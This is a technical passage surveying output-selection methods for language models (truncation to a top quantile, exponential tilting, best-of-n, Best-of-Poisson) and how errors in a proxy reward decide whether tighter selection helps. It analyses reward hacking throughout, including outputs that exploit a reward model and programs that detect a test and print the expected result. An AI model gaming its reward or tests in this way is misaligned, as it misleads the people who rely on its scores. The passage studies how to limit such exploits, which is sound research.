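Among policies with the same KL divergence from the reference model, the tilt has the highest mean proxy reward. A policy with the same divergence and a higher mean reward would score higher on the objective that the tilt maximises, which is impossible. The tilt improves on truncation by giving less probability to outputs that barely pass the cutoff and more to those at the very top.

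The ranking of the policies depends on which measure of divergence is held fixed. At a χ²-divergence of 9, the χ² policy scores 0.956 and the other two score 0.950. If no density ratio may exceed 10, truncation scores 0.950, the χ² policy 0.933 and the tilt 0.900. Each method is the most efficient by its own measure, so a claim that one of them makes the best use of a given divergence means little without a reason for choosing that divergence. Gui and colleagues use KL as a proxy for unwanted changes in the rest of a model's behaviour. A designer who fears rare, harmful outputs but doesn't know where they might occur has more reason to limit the largest density ratio.

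### Rankings and raw scores

With evenly spread scores, the tilt's largest density ratio is only about 2.7 times the truncated policy's. The gap can be much wider when a few outputs score far above the rest. If scores run from 0 to R_max, the χ² policy's ratio is at most R_max/β + 1, while Huang and colleagues point out that the tilt's ratio can grow like exp(R_max/β).

To see the effect in the running example, suppose the reward model gives exploits a score of 2 instead of just above 1 and leaves all other scores unchanged. Every policy in the table again has a KL divergence of 2.30, with β readjusted where necessary.

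| Policy | Exploits, if they score just above 1 | Mean true reward | Exploits, if they score 2 | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1% | 0.94 | 1% | 0.94 |
| χ² policy | 1.6% | 0.94 | 10% | 0.86 |
| Exponential tilt | 2.6% | 0.94 | 37% | 0.50 |

When the exploits score just above 1, the choice of method hardly matters. When they score 2, the tilt returns them 37% of the time, close to the maximum of 43% at this KL divergence. The tilt's mean proxy reward rises to 1.25, against 0.96 for truncation, but its true reward is no better than that of a single reference draw. The truncated policy doesn't change, because the exploits already ranked highest.

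*Best-of-Tails* (2026) calls the linear re-weighting the more pessimistic strategy and cites earlier work arguing that KL regularisation can be too weak to prevent reward hacking reliably. The example is consistent with both points, although the χ² policy also gives far more weight to the exploits than truncation does.

Sriraman and Block built a family of cases in which no setting of β solves this problem for the χ² policy. In one case, the outputs B, C and P have reference probabilities 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 0.25 and 1, but their true rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0, so P is an exploit. Truncation at q = 0.2 returns P 5% of the time and has a mean true reward of 0.95. The best χ² policy returns P 17% of the time and has a mean true reward of only 0.83. With a larger β it would return B more often, and with a smaller β it would return P more often.

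The χ² policy does better than the truncated policy if the scores are right. With true rewards of 1 for P, 0.25 for C and 0 for B, the same χ² policy would earn 0.38 and the truncated policy 0.29. Truncation ignores the size of a lead in score, which helps when large leads tend to be errors but discards useful information when they are real. A large lead is more trustworthy when the score is something like the share of software tests passed than when it comes from a reward model trained on comparisons.

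A developer can also keep the exponential shape and drop the raw scores. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each score with its quantile, the share of reference outputs that score no higher, before applying the KL penalty. If the reward model's scores are finely graded, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the running example, the tilt then returns exploits at most 2.7% of the time, however high their raw score. So most of the tilt's problems in the table come from the raw scores rather than the KL penalty. Gui and colleagues proved that this version of the tilt has the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence when wins are judged by the score it uses.

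Using quantile scores also gives the normaliser Z a simple exact value, β × (exp(1/β) − 1). With raw scores, a few very high values can dominate Z. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Their method still needs reference outputs for each prompt to estimate the quantiles, and they found that generating more of these improved performance.

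A pass-or-fail reward brings the tilt even closer to truncation. If every output in the top tenth gets a reward of 1, every other output gets 0, and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, then the density ratio is 9.996 above the threshold and about 0.0005 below it, which is nearly the truncated policy. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) provides some independent support for thresholds. It treats the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which the reward designer moves first and the KL-regularised optimiser responds. The best reward for this optimiser has a threshold structure, although this doesn't show that the threshold should be a fixed quantile.

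### The link to conditional value at risk

The mean proxy reward of the truncated policy is a familiar quantity in finance. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of a random quantity X at level q is the average of X over its highest fraction q. If X is a bank's loss and q is 0.05, it is the average loss in the worst twentieth of cases. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives two equivalent expressions for it:

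CVaR_q(X) = the minimum over μ of μ + E[(X − μ)₊]/q

CVaR_q(X) = the maximum of E_Q[X] over all distributions Q whose density ratio to the original one is at most 1/q.

If X is the proxy reward of a draw from the reference model, the maximum over distributions is the capped problem that truncation solves. The minimum over μ is the dual of that problem, and the best μ is the threshold λ_q. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) contains a proof that the maximum and minimum are equal.

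Other papers write the cap in different notation. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a confidence level β, which corresponds to 1 − q, so the largest density ratio is 1/(1 − β). *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an agent's returns, where low values are bad, so its CVaR is the average of the lowest fraction and is written as a minimum over distributions instead of a maximum.

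In risk management, the re-weighted distribution is a pessimistic assumption. The planner prepares for bad outcomes to be up to 1/q times as likely as the model predicts. Truncation actually re-weights the distribution in favour of outputs that score well, making them up to 1/q times as likely.

The pessimistic reading still applies to costs the proxy omits. Under a cap of 1/q, the expected hidden cost is at most CVaR_q(c), the average cost of the costliest fraction q of reference outputs. This is never higher than the bound E_ref[c]/q and can be much lower. For example, if hidden costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, their mean is 0.1. At q = 0.1, E_ref[c]/q is then 1.0, while the costliest tenth averages only 0.19. In the running example, where exploits cost 100, both bounds are 1.0. Designers who know something about the distribution of costs, and not only the average, can therefore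 justify a smaller q.

*On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* also treats density ratios with a floor as well as a cap. In output selection, a floor keeps the reverse KL divergence finite. The best policy under both limits is a mixture of the reference policy and a truncated one. Suppose the system samples from the full reference policy one time in ten and otherwise from its top tenth. The density ratio is then 0.1 below the threshold and 9.1 above it, and the reverse KL divergence is 1.85. In the running example, this lowers the mean proxy reward from 0.951 to 0.906, but the system can still produce every output that the reference policy can.

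## Sampling by rejection, top-of-N selection and best-of-n

Every method below draws answers from π_ref, scores them and returns one of them, because nobody can list every answer a language model might give and divide the probabilities of the best ones by q. The number of draws is therefore the natural measure of how much computation a method needs.

### Rejection with a known threshold

Suppose the developers already know the threshold λ_q for a prompt. The system then works as follows:

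1. Draw an output y from π_ref and compute its score r̂(y).
2. If the score is above λ_q, return y.
3. If the score equals λ_q, return y with probability (q − P(r̂ > λ_q)) / P(r̂ = λ_q).
4. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

Each draw is accepted with probability q, so the system needs 1/q draws on average. It returns an exact sample from π_q. The third step matters only when outputs tie at the threshold. With the four outputs A to D and q = 0.1, the system always accepts D and accepts C one time in three, which reproduces the even split between C and D.

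The number of draws varies widely. At q = 0.1 the average is 10, but about one query in a hundred takes more than 44. A service with a time limit has to cap the number of draws, and if it reaches the cap without accepting one, it either abstains or returns an ordinary reference draw.

This is the simplest case of rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. In the general method, the system accepts y with probability w(y)/M, where w is the density ratio of the target policy to the reference model and M is an upper bound on w. For truncation, the ratio is either M or zero away from the threshold, so the system accepts or rejects those outputs without randomness. With the smallest valid M, the average number of draws per accepted sample equals the largest density ratio. Policies that put more weight on the highest-reward outputs therefore need more draws to sample exactly.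 In the earlier comparison at a KL divergence of 2.30, truncation needs 10 draws on average, the χ² policy needs 16.5 and the exponential tilt needs 27.

Developers can estimate λ_q from a pilot batch. With 1,000 pilot draws and a target of q = 0.1, the fraction that the estimated threshold actually keeps has a standard deviation of about 0.01. A pilot batch is worthwhile if the system will answer the same prompt many times, as it might when generating training data. If the prompt will be answered only once, the pilot batch takes far more compute than the answer.

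### Ranking a batch when the threshold is unknown

For one-off questions, Sriraman and Block use the ranking within a single batch in place of the threshold:

1. Draw N outputs from π_ref and score them.
2. Rank them by score, breaking ties at random.
3. Let k = ⌈qN⌉, which is qN rounded up to a whole number.
4. Return one of the top k at random, each with probability 1/k.

The cap on the density ratio holds exactly for every N. Each of the N draws has at most a 1/k chance of being returned, so the probability of returning a given output y is at most (N/k) × π_ref(y). Since k is at least qN, this is at most π_ref(y)/q. The bound on hidden costs therefore applies to this procedure as well as to π_q.

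The procedure matches π_q itself less closely. Sriraman and Block's upper bound of 1/N on the total variation distance between the two cannot be right. At q = 0.1 and N = 10, k is 1, so the procedure returns the best of ten draws. With probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, all ten miss the top tenth and the procedure returns something that π_q never would. The distance is therefore about 0.35, which exceeds the stated bound of 0.1.

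Because the procedure respects the cap, its distance from π_q is simply the probability that it returns an output from outside the top fraction. If qN is a whole number and scores don't tie, this equals

(1 − q) × P(exactly qN of the N draws lie in the top fraction) ≈ √((1 − q) / (2πqN)).

It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many draws. The table applies this to the running example at q = 0.1.

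| Draws N | Shortlist k | Returned from outside the top tenth | Exploits | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 1.0% | 0.900 |
| 100 | 10 | 12% | 1.0% | 0.936 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.940 |
| Exact π_q | – | 0% | 1.0% | 0.941 |

The loss in reward is small because most of the samples that fall below the threshold are only just below it. For the same reason, the procedure comes close to the truncated policy's proxy win rate, the probability that its output scores higher than a draw from the reference policy, with ties counting one half. Sriraman and Block derive the procedure's win rate in their appendix. For scores without ties, it is 1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)), which is within 1/(N + 1) of the truncated policy's 1 − q/2.

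Because k is rounded up, an extra draw can lower the proxy win rate. With ten draws at q = 0.1, the procedure returns the best one and has a win rate of 0.909. With eleven, k rises to 2 and the win rate falls to 0.875. Sriraman and Block describe performance as monotone in N, which is true of their lower bound but not of the win rate itself. A developer can avoid this drop by choosing N as a multiple of 1/q.

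### How few draws could suffice

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, ask how close any selection rule can come to a target policy if it must return one of n reference draws. The rule may be as clever as it likes and may know the target exactly. Like the maximiser that chose among fresh draws, it still can't make an output more than n times as likely as it was under π_ref. Whatever the target policy gives to outputs beyond n times their reference probability is out of reach, so

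total variation distance ≥ E_n(target‖π_ref),

where the right-hand side is the E_M-divergence with M = n. For the truncated policy it equals 1 − nq as long as nq is below 1. With five draws at q = 0.1, every rule is off by at least 0.5.

For truncation, a direct argument gives a slightly stronger limit. With probability (1 − q)ⁿ, none of the n draws lies in the top fraction, so the rule has to return something that π_q excludes. Its distance from π_q is therefore at least (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 0.59 for five draws at q = 0.1. Sriraman and Block use the same event to show that, in the worst case, any rule needs on the order of (1/q) × log(1/δ) draws to come within δ of the best win rate available under the cap.

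Rejection with a known threshold attains this limit exactly. If the system stops after n draws and falls back on an ordinary draw, its distance from π_q is (1 − q)ⁿ, the smallest any rule can achieve. Best-of-n also attains the limit, without knowing the threshold, as long as n is at most 1/q, because it returns an output from the top fraction whenever the batch contains one and its density ratio never exceeds n. With more than 1/q draws, not knowing the threshold leads to much larger errors. After 100 draws at q = 0.1, rejection with the right threshold has an error of 0.003%, while top-of-N selection, which ranks the batch instead, has an error of 12%.

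The cap lets us sample the truncated policy with few draws. Block and Polyanskiy also consider targets for which we know only an average divergence. If this is the KL divergence, the number of draws needed to guarantee an error of at most ε grows like exp(KL/ε), up to logarithmic factors. For a KL divergence of 2.30 and an error of 0.1, that is about e²³, or ten billion. In their hard case, the target returns some output with probability 2ε, but the reference policy produces it with probability only ε/n. A batch of n draws contains this output with probability at most ε, so any rule for choosing from the batch returns it with a probability at least ε too low. A truncated policy with the same KL divergence has no such output, and 22 draws are enough for an error of 0.1 if the threshold is known.

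### Ties and pass-or-fail scores

A tie-break should not favour any kind of output. Sriraman and Block attach an independent random number to each draw and use it to order draws with equal scores. Choosing the shorter of two tied answers would leave the cap intact, since no draw would have more than a 1/k chance of being chosen, but it would also select for brevity.

Most outputs tie with others when the score is only pass or fail, as in a software test. Let p be the share of reference outputs that pass.

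If p is above q, every output in the top fraction passes, so the truncated policy is the reference policy conditioned on passing, whatever the value of q. With p = 0.3, cuts at 0.2 and 0.01 give the same policy, in which passing outputs are only 3.3 times as likely as under the reference policy. A system that returns the first passing output needs 3.3 draws on average.

If p is below q, passing outputs can't fill the kept fraction, and failures make up the rest. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.1, the truncated policy returns a pass only 20% of the time. Even if a batch of 100 contains two passes, the procedure will usually return a failure. If the test is reliable, a developer should just return a pass. The cap is worth using only if some passes are likely to be exploits, such as programs that detect the test and print the expected result.

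Filtering scores at the 0.9-quantile gives the wrong result here whether or not the filter keeps ties. The quantile is a fail, so a filter that keeps scores at or above it keeps every output and leaves the reference policy unchanged. A filter that keeps only scores strictly above it keeps only passes, with a density ratio of 50 instead of the intended 10.

Pass-or-fail scores also rule out near misses. Suppose exactly a tenth of outputs pass and q = 0.1, so π_q always returns a pass. With 100 draws, the batch procedure returns a failure 12% of the time, and its proxy win rate is 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the truncated policy. This 0.06 gap is well above 1/(N + 1), so Sriraman and Block's win-rate bound needs the assumption that scores are finely graded.

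### One threshold per prompt

Each prompt has its own threshold λ_q. Estimating one threshold from a large collection of prompts and using it everywhere would produce a policy that behaves quite differently, although it would save a lot of work.

One reason is how developers train reward models. The usual method compares two answers to the same prompt, and the predicted probability that people prefer one to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of these differences, so the training data don't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. Gui and colleagues therefore use a separate score distribution for each prompt.

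Suppose two prompts occur equally often, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the first and from −0.18 to 0.82 for the second. A shared threshold of 0.81 keeps 10% of all outputs, but 19% for the first prompt and 1% for the second. Rejection sampling therefore needs about 5 draws on average for the first and 100 for the second, and the factor in the hidden-cost bound varies in the same way. If the second prompt's scores were another 0.02 lower, no output for it would pass and the rejection loop would never end.

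A team could instead use the common threshold to filter a collection of prompt-answer pairs. No pair then becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the cap holds for pairs. But 95% of the surviving pairs come from the first prompt, so the filter has mostly selected prompts rather than answers, possibly because of an arbitrary offset in the reward model.

A common threshold makes more sense when scores, such as the share of tests a program passes, are comparable across prompts. Even then, the largest density ratio varies by prompt and is highest where good outputs are rarest.

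### Best-of-n

Best-of-n is the batch procedure with a shortlist of one. Its output distribution is easiest to describe in terms of the score quantile u, which is evenly spread between 0 and 1 under the reference policy if scores don't tie. The winner's quantile is below u exactly when all n draws are below u, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density

n × uⁿ⁻¹.

This is also the density ratio of best-of-n to the reference policy. It rises smoothly with reward to a maximum of n. For n = 10, an output at the 90th percentile is 3.9 times as likely as under the reference policy, and one at the median is only 0.02 times as likely. Truncation at q = 1/n has the same maximum ratio, but every output in the top 1/n has that ratio.

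Averaging the logarithm of this ratio under best-of-n gives the KL divergence:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log u under the density n × uⁿ⁻¹ is −1/n. Truncation at q = 1/n has a KL divergence of log n, so for large n best-of-n comes out almost one unit lower.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound when outputs are discrete. In their example, two outputs are equally likely and one scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. With outputs A to D and n = 10, the true value is 1.30 and the formula gives 1.40.

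The discrepancy comes from batches that contain the same output more than once. If no output has a reference probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is nearly exact for paragraphs of text, where δ is tiny, but it can be badly wrong for multiple-choice answers or one-word replies. For those cases, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator that uses the reference probability of the returned output.

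Gui and colleagues showed that best-of-n has close to the highest proxy win rate possible for its KL divergence. At the same divergence, the optimal policy, which is the exponential tilt of score quantiles, has a win rate less than one percentage point higher. The gap is largest at n = 2, and at n = 31 the two win rates agree to four decimal places.

The drawback of best-of-n is that every answer requires n generations. To avoid this, Gui and colleagues trained a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution. Training on just the best draws improved the model only marginally, so they added a loss that also uses the worst draw of each batch. The trained model needs one draw per answer, but it only approximates the best-of-n distribution, and nothing in the training keeps its density ratio below n.

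### Truncation at a random threshold

Best-of-n is also a form of truncation, in which the threshold is the second-highest score in the batch and so changes with every batch. If that score is t, we know only that the winner is a reference draw that scored above t, so it has the distribution of the reference policy conditioned on scoring above t.

The n draws divide the range of score quantiles from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length. Two gaps lie above the second-highest draw, so the kept fraction Q averages

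E[Q] = 2/(n + 1).

The same argument applies to the general batch procedure, which cuts at the score ranked k + 1 and keeps a fraction Q of the reference distribution, where Q averages (k + 1)/(N + 1). For a given Q, the truncated policy has a win rate of 1 − Q/2, so averaging over Q gives Sriraman and Block's win-rate formula.

The full distribution of Q under best-of-n has density n(n − 1) × Q × (1 − Q)ⁿ⁻². An output at quantile u survives the cut when Q is at least 1 − u, and its density ratio is then 1/Q. Averaging over the random cut cancels the factor Q and recovers the smooth curve:

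∫ (1/Q) × n(n − 1) × Q × (1 − Q)ⁿ⁻² dQ, from 1 − u to 1, = n × uⁿ⁻¹.

For n = 31, Q averages one sixteenth but varies widely. The cut keeps more than a tenth of the reference policy in about 17% of batches and less than a hundredth in about 4%. Very tight cuts do disproportionate damage because the density ratio depends on 1/Q. A fixed cut at one sixteenth has a maximum density ratio of 16, while the random cut has an average 1/Q of 31. The gain in win rate depends only on the average of Q, so the variation nearly doubles the exposure to exploits without increasing the win rate.

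### The running example

In the running example, best-of-n avoids an exploit with probability 0.999ⁿ, and its mean true reward is

n/(n + 1) × 0.999ⁿ.

The first factor is the gain from better ordinary outputs, and the second is the loss from exploits. Their product peaks at n = 31. The table compares n = 31 with three fixed cuts, each matching it in one respect.

| Policy | KL | Largest density ratio | Exploits | Mean score quantile | Mean true reward |
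|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 31 | 2.47 | 31 | 3.1% | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| Truncation, same KL (q = 0.085) | 2.47 | 11.8 | 1.2% | 0.958 | 0.947 |
| Truncation, same mean quantile (q = 0.0625) | 2.77 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.969 | 0.954 |
| Truncation, same largest ratio (q = 0.032) | 3.43 | 31 | 3.1% | 0.984 | 0.954 |

At the same KL divergence, truncation returns fewer than half as many exploits as best-of-n and has a higher true reward, but its outputs rank lower on the proxy. If the proxy had no exploits, this lower rank would make best-of-n the better choice at this KL divergence. When the two methods are instead matched on their largest density ratio, truncation has both a higher true reward and a higher proxy rank, and Taylor's theorem guarantees the higher proxy rank.

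These rows describe exact truncation, which requires knowing the threshold. A user who is limited to 31 draws and doesn't know the threshold gains nothing by widening the shortlist. Returning one of the top two at random halves the rate of exploits to about 1.6%, but an equal loss in ordinary quality offsets this, so the mean true reward stays at 0.939.

With 100 draws, returning the best one gives an exploit 9.5% of the time and a mean true reward of 0.896. Returning one of the top five at random lowers the exploit rate to 2% and raises the mean to 0.951. Someone who already has a large batch can therefore undo most of the over-optimisation without drawing more samples, by picking at random from the top few.

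### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Two other methods soften best-of-n, but they aim at the exponential tilt and not at the truncated policy.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) keeps the batch of n draws and replaces the final choice by a weighted lottery. The system returns draw i with probability

exp(r̂(y_i)/β) / Σ exp(r̂(y_j)/β),

where the sum runs over the batch. As the temperature β approaches zero, the highest score takes all the weight and the method becomes best-of-n. As β grows, the weights even out and the output becomes an ordinary reference draw. For a fixed β, a larger batch brings the output distribution closer to the exponential tilt with the same β.

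The paper bounds the remaining distance by

KL(π_tilt‖π_soft) ≤ log(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(r̂/β) divided by the square of its mean, both under the reference policy. With evenly spread scores and β = 0.1, V is 4, so 31 draws bring the divergence down to at most 0.12. The paper also gives a bound for any scores between 0 and 1, namely sinh²(1/(2β))/n. For the same β and n this comes to about 178, which guarantees nothing useful. The difference reflects how badly a few rare, high scores can slow the convergence.

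Slow convergence can protect against exploits. When exploits score 2 in the running example, the tilt with a KL divergence of 2.30 returns them 37% of the time. Soft best-of-n with 31 draws returns them at most 3.1% of the time at any temperature, because only 3.1% of batches contain one. This protection comes entirely from the small batch. With 1,000 draws, 63% of batches contain an exploit, and selection within the batch strongly favours it.

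Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, the batch size and the temperature. (They write λ for the inverse of the temperature, while the original paper writes λ for the temperature itself, so a high λ means harder selection in one and gentler selection in the other.) Their alternative, *Best-of-Poisson*, has a single setting μ:

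1. Draw a whole number m from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.
2. Draw m + 1 outputs from π_ref and score them.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

The extra draw ensures that there is always something to return. On average the method makes μ + 1 draws, and its density over score quantiles is

(μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1)).

The density ratio is largest at the top, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of draws. In best-of-n, the largest ratio also equals the number of draws. Because the number of draws is random here, a developer can adjust the strength of selection continuously by changing μ. At μ = 0.5, for instance, the system makes one draw about 61% of the time and two draws 30% of the time, which gives a policy between the reference policy and best-of-2.

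The curve is close to an exponential in u. Khalaf and colleagues assume evenly spread scores and compare Best-of-Poisson with the exponential tilt that has the same mean proxy reward. They find that the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the reference policy exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007. Without training anything, a developer can therefore closely approximate the policy that KL-regularised training aims for, provided that the scores are quantiles or similarly evenly spread.

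In the original running example, where exploits score just above 1, Best-of-Poisson and the exponential tilt reach mean true rewards of 0.938 and 0.939 at their best settings, about the same as best-of-31. The best fixed cut, at q = 0.045, reaches 0.956.

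## How the proxy's errors decide whether a tighter cut helps

A tighter cut never lowers the mean proxy reward. Whether it raises the true reward depends on how good the highest-scoring outputs really are, and therefore on the kind of errors the proxy makes.

### True reward along the ranking

Let Q(u) be the mean true reward of the outputs at score quantile u, with the highest scores at u = 1. If scores don't tie, the reference policy's mean true reward μ is the plain average of Q from 0 to 1, and the truncated policy's is the average over the top fraction:

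T(q) = (1/q) × ∫ Q(u) du, from 1 − q to 1.

Q rises all the way to u = 1 when the proxy is perfect. If the proxy is pure noise, Q is flat at μ, so no cut helps. Outputs that exploit the proxy make Q fall near u = 1.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use the same curve in *Whether or Where?* to study best-of-n, which averages Q with weights n × uⁿ⁻¹. To check a reward model, they propose the *tail excess*, the average of Q(u) − μ over the top of the ranking. Over the top fraction q, this equals T(q) − μ, which is truncation's gain over an ordinary reference draw. Computing the tail excess to audit best-of-n therefore also measures whether truncation works. On real reward models, the tail excess was negative only in some code-generation cases.

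The statistic depends only on the ranking, but estimating it requires someone to judge the true quality of the outputs above the threshold. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, judging 2,500 independent draws from the truncated policy estimates T(q) with a standard error of at most 0.01.

### The condition for the best cut

Suppose a designer loosens the cut slightly. The outputs that newly pass have a mean true reward of Q(1 − q), while those already kept average T(q). The overall mean rises if the newcomers are better than that average:

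dT/dq = (Q(1 − q) − T(q)) / q.

So tightening helps as long as outputs at the threshold are worse than the average above it. At the best cut the two are equal:

Q(1 − q) = T(q).

If Q never falls, tightening the cut never hurts. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, T also has a single peak, and the best threshold lies below the peak of Q. Truncation always keeps the outputs with the highest proxy rewards, even when they are bad, so the threshold must be low enough to keep good outputs that offset them.

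In the running example, Q(u) is u/0.999 up to u = 0.999 and 0 beyond it. For q of at least 0.001, this gives

T(q) = (2 − q − 0.001999/q) / 1.998.

The true reward peaks at 0.956, where q = √0.001999 ≈ √(2 × 0.001) ≈ 4.5%. An output at the threshold has the same true reward. At this cut, exploits make up 2.2% of returned outputs, and the kept fraction is 45 times the fraction beyond the peak of Q. The worst-case formula for hidden costs gave almost the same cut.

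A cut that is too loose by some factor lowers T as much as one that is too tight by the same factor, because the sum q + 0.001999/q is the same for both. Cuts at 0.1 and 0.02 both give T = 0.941, and a tenfold error in either direction gives 0.775. A rough estimate of the exploit rate is enough to choose q, because the best q grows with the square root of that rate. If exploits were four times as common as the designer believed, the chosen q would be too small by a factor of two, and T would be about 0.02 below its maximum.

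### Three kinds of independent error

Exploits are a crude model of error. A smoother one adds random noise to every score:

r̂ = r* + ξ,

where the error ξ is independent of the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse what happens in this model when a selector keeps the top fraction α by proxy reward. Their α is the kept fraction q. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. They call the law weak if further selection becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful, and they judge this mainly by the correlation between proxy and true reward among the survivors.

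The table shows the mean true reward for three kinds of error. The true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in every column, so the correlation between proxy and true reward over all reference outputs is always 0.945. The power-law errors exceed a large value x with a probability proportional to 1/x³.

| Kept fraction q | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
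|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Limit as q → 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The three proxies give nearly the same results for cuts down to the top tenth. With tighter cuts, results keep improving under the first proxy, stall under the second, and lose most of their earlier gains under the third. A developer who knows only the correlation can't tell which column applies.

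Exponential errors produce the plateau because they are memoryless, meaning that if an error exceeds some level, the expected excess is the same however high that level is. Once the threshold exceeds the highest possible true reward, a higher score is no longer evidence of higher true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that above this point the correlation between score and true reward among the surviving samples is exactly zero, and their mean true reward stays constant as the threshold rises.

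If the errors and the true reward are both normal, the correlation among survivors also tends to zero, but only in proportion to 1/√(log(1/α)), and it stays positive. This decline does no harm, because the survivors become more alike in true reward while their average keeps rising.

Power-law errors can make the correlation between score and true reward negative among survivors. If ξ has a density proportional to x^(−β), an error known to exceed x exceeds it by x/(β − 2) on average. A sample with true reward 0.2 needs a larger error to pass a high threshold m than one with true reward 0.9. If both pass, the sample with the lower true reward therefore exceeds m by more on average and tends to have the higher score. The correlation can fall to about −1/2, for β near 4. As α shrinks further, the mean true reward returns to that of the reference policy.

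### How far the rule of thumb applies

From these results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counter-productive to keep a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward before selection. The right-hand side is the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of the true reward. The rule is very restrictive. A correlation of 0.9 would permit keeping no less than the top 48%, a correlation of 0.99 no less than 14%, and a safe cut at 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995.

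The rule fails as a general limit in the paper's own cases. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and true reward, the top 48% of samples average 0.74 standard deviations above the mean true reward and the top 1% average 2.40, so following the rule would lose most of the gain. With exponential errors, tightening the cut eventually stops helping but never does harm.

The rule comes closest to applying when the true reward is bounded and the errors follow a power law, but even in the table's last column it is too cautious. It gives a cut of 0.35 there, while the best cut is near 0.09 and raises the true reward from 0.82 to 0.91. One reason is that the paper mistakenly takes the standard deviation of a uniformly distributed true reward to be √12 instead of 1/√12. In the exponential case, this makes the paper's value for the start of the plateau twelve times too large when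 errors are small.

The true reward may also have a power-law tail. If its tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation among survivors tends to 1 as the cut tightens, because an extreme score then usually reflects an extremely good output. If the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation becomes negative, but possibly only at a very tight cut. In one such example, the rule gives a smallest safe fraction of 1/256, but harm begins only when the fraction kept falls to about one in four million.

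The rule can also be too lax if errors depend on the true reward. Suppose a proxy ranks everything correctly except the top 1%, whose order it reverses. The correlation is then 0.999998 and the rule permits α = 0.002, although every cut below 0.01 gives a lower true reward than a cut at 0.01. The loss here is tiny, but a correlation measured over all outputs contains little information about the few that a tight cut keeps.

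### Why the tail of the error decides

Gui, Shao and colleagues turn these cases into a general theorem for bounded true rewards and independent errors. An extreme score has two possible explanations: a good output or a lucky error. Raising the assumed true reward by one unit makes the required error one unit smaller, and the theorem depends on how much more probable this makes the score. If p is the error's density, the gain in log-probability at large errors tends to

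λ* = the limit of −d/dt log p(t) as t grows.

At the top of the ranking, Q then approaches the mean of the true reward after re-weighting its reference distribution by exp(λ* r*). There are three regimes:

- With normal errors, λ* is infinite. Only the best outputs remain a credible explanation of an extreme score, and Q approaches the highest possible true reward.
- With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides and a scale b, λ* is 1/b. Q levels off somewhere between μ and the maximum. For b = 0.1 and an evenly spread true reward, this is again 0.90.
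- With heavier tails, such as power-law or log-normal ones, λ* is zero. An extreme score says nothing about the true reward, and Q returns to μ.

The result for the last regime corrects a numerical finding by El-Mhamdi and Hoang. Their computations for log-normal errors suggested that the mean true reward rises, falls and then rises again as the cut tightens, though they warned that the numbers might be unreliable. Any second rise would have to end, because the mean true reward tends to its value under the reference model.

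Tightening the cut never lowers Q, whatever the distribution of true rewards, if the logarithm of the error's density never curves upwards, as with normal and Laplace errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues also prove that for any other smooth error density, there is a distribution of true rewards, with just two possible values, for which Q falls at some point as the cut tightens.

The true reward rises or falls at very different rates depending on the errors. With normal errors, it approaches its maximum so slowly that each further gain takes many times more draws. With the power-law errors in the table, the remaining advantage over the reference mean shrinks roughly as the cube root of q, so a thousandfold tighter cut eventually removes about nine tenths of it. The shape of the tail also largely determines where a tighter cut starts to do harm. For a pass-or-fail reward with half the outputs passing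 and errors from a Student t-distribution, the best n for best-of-n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes these values.

Even rare heavy-tailed errors determine the limit of Q as q tends to zero. Suppose most scores have normal errors, but one output in 10,000 has a power-law error, perhaps because a formatting bug makes the reward model misscore it. In that limit, these outputs fill the top of the ranking and Q returns to μ. At q = 0.1, though, the density cap ensures that at most one in 1,000 of the outputs kept has a power-law error.

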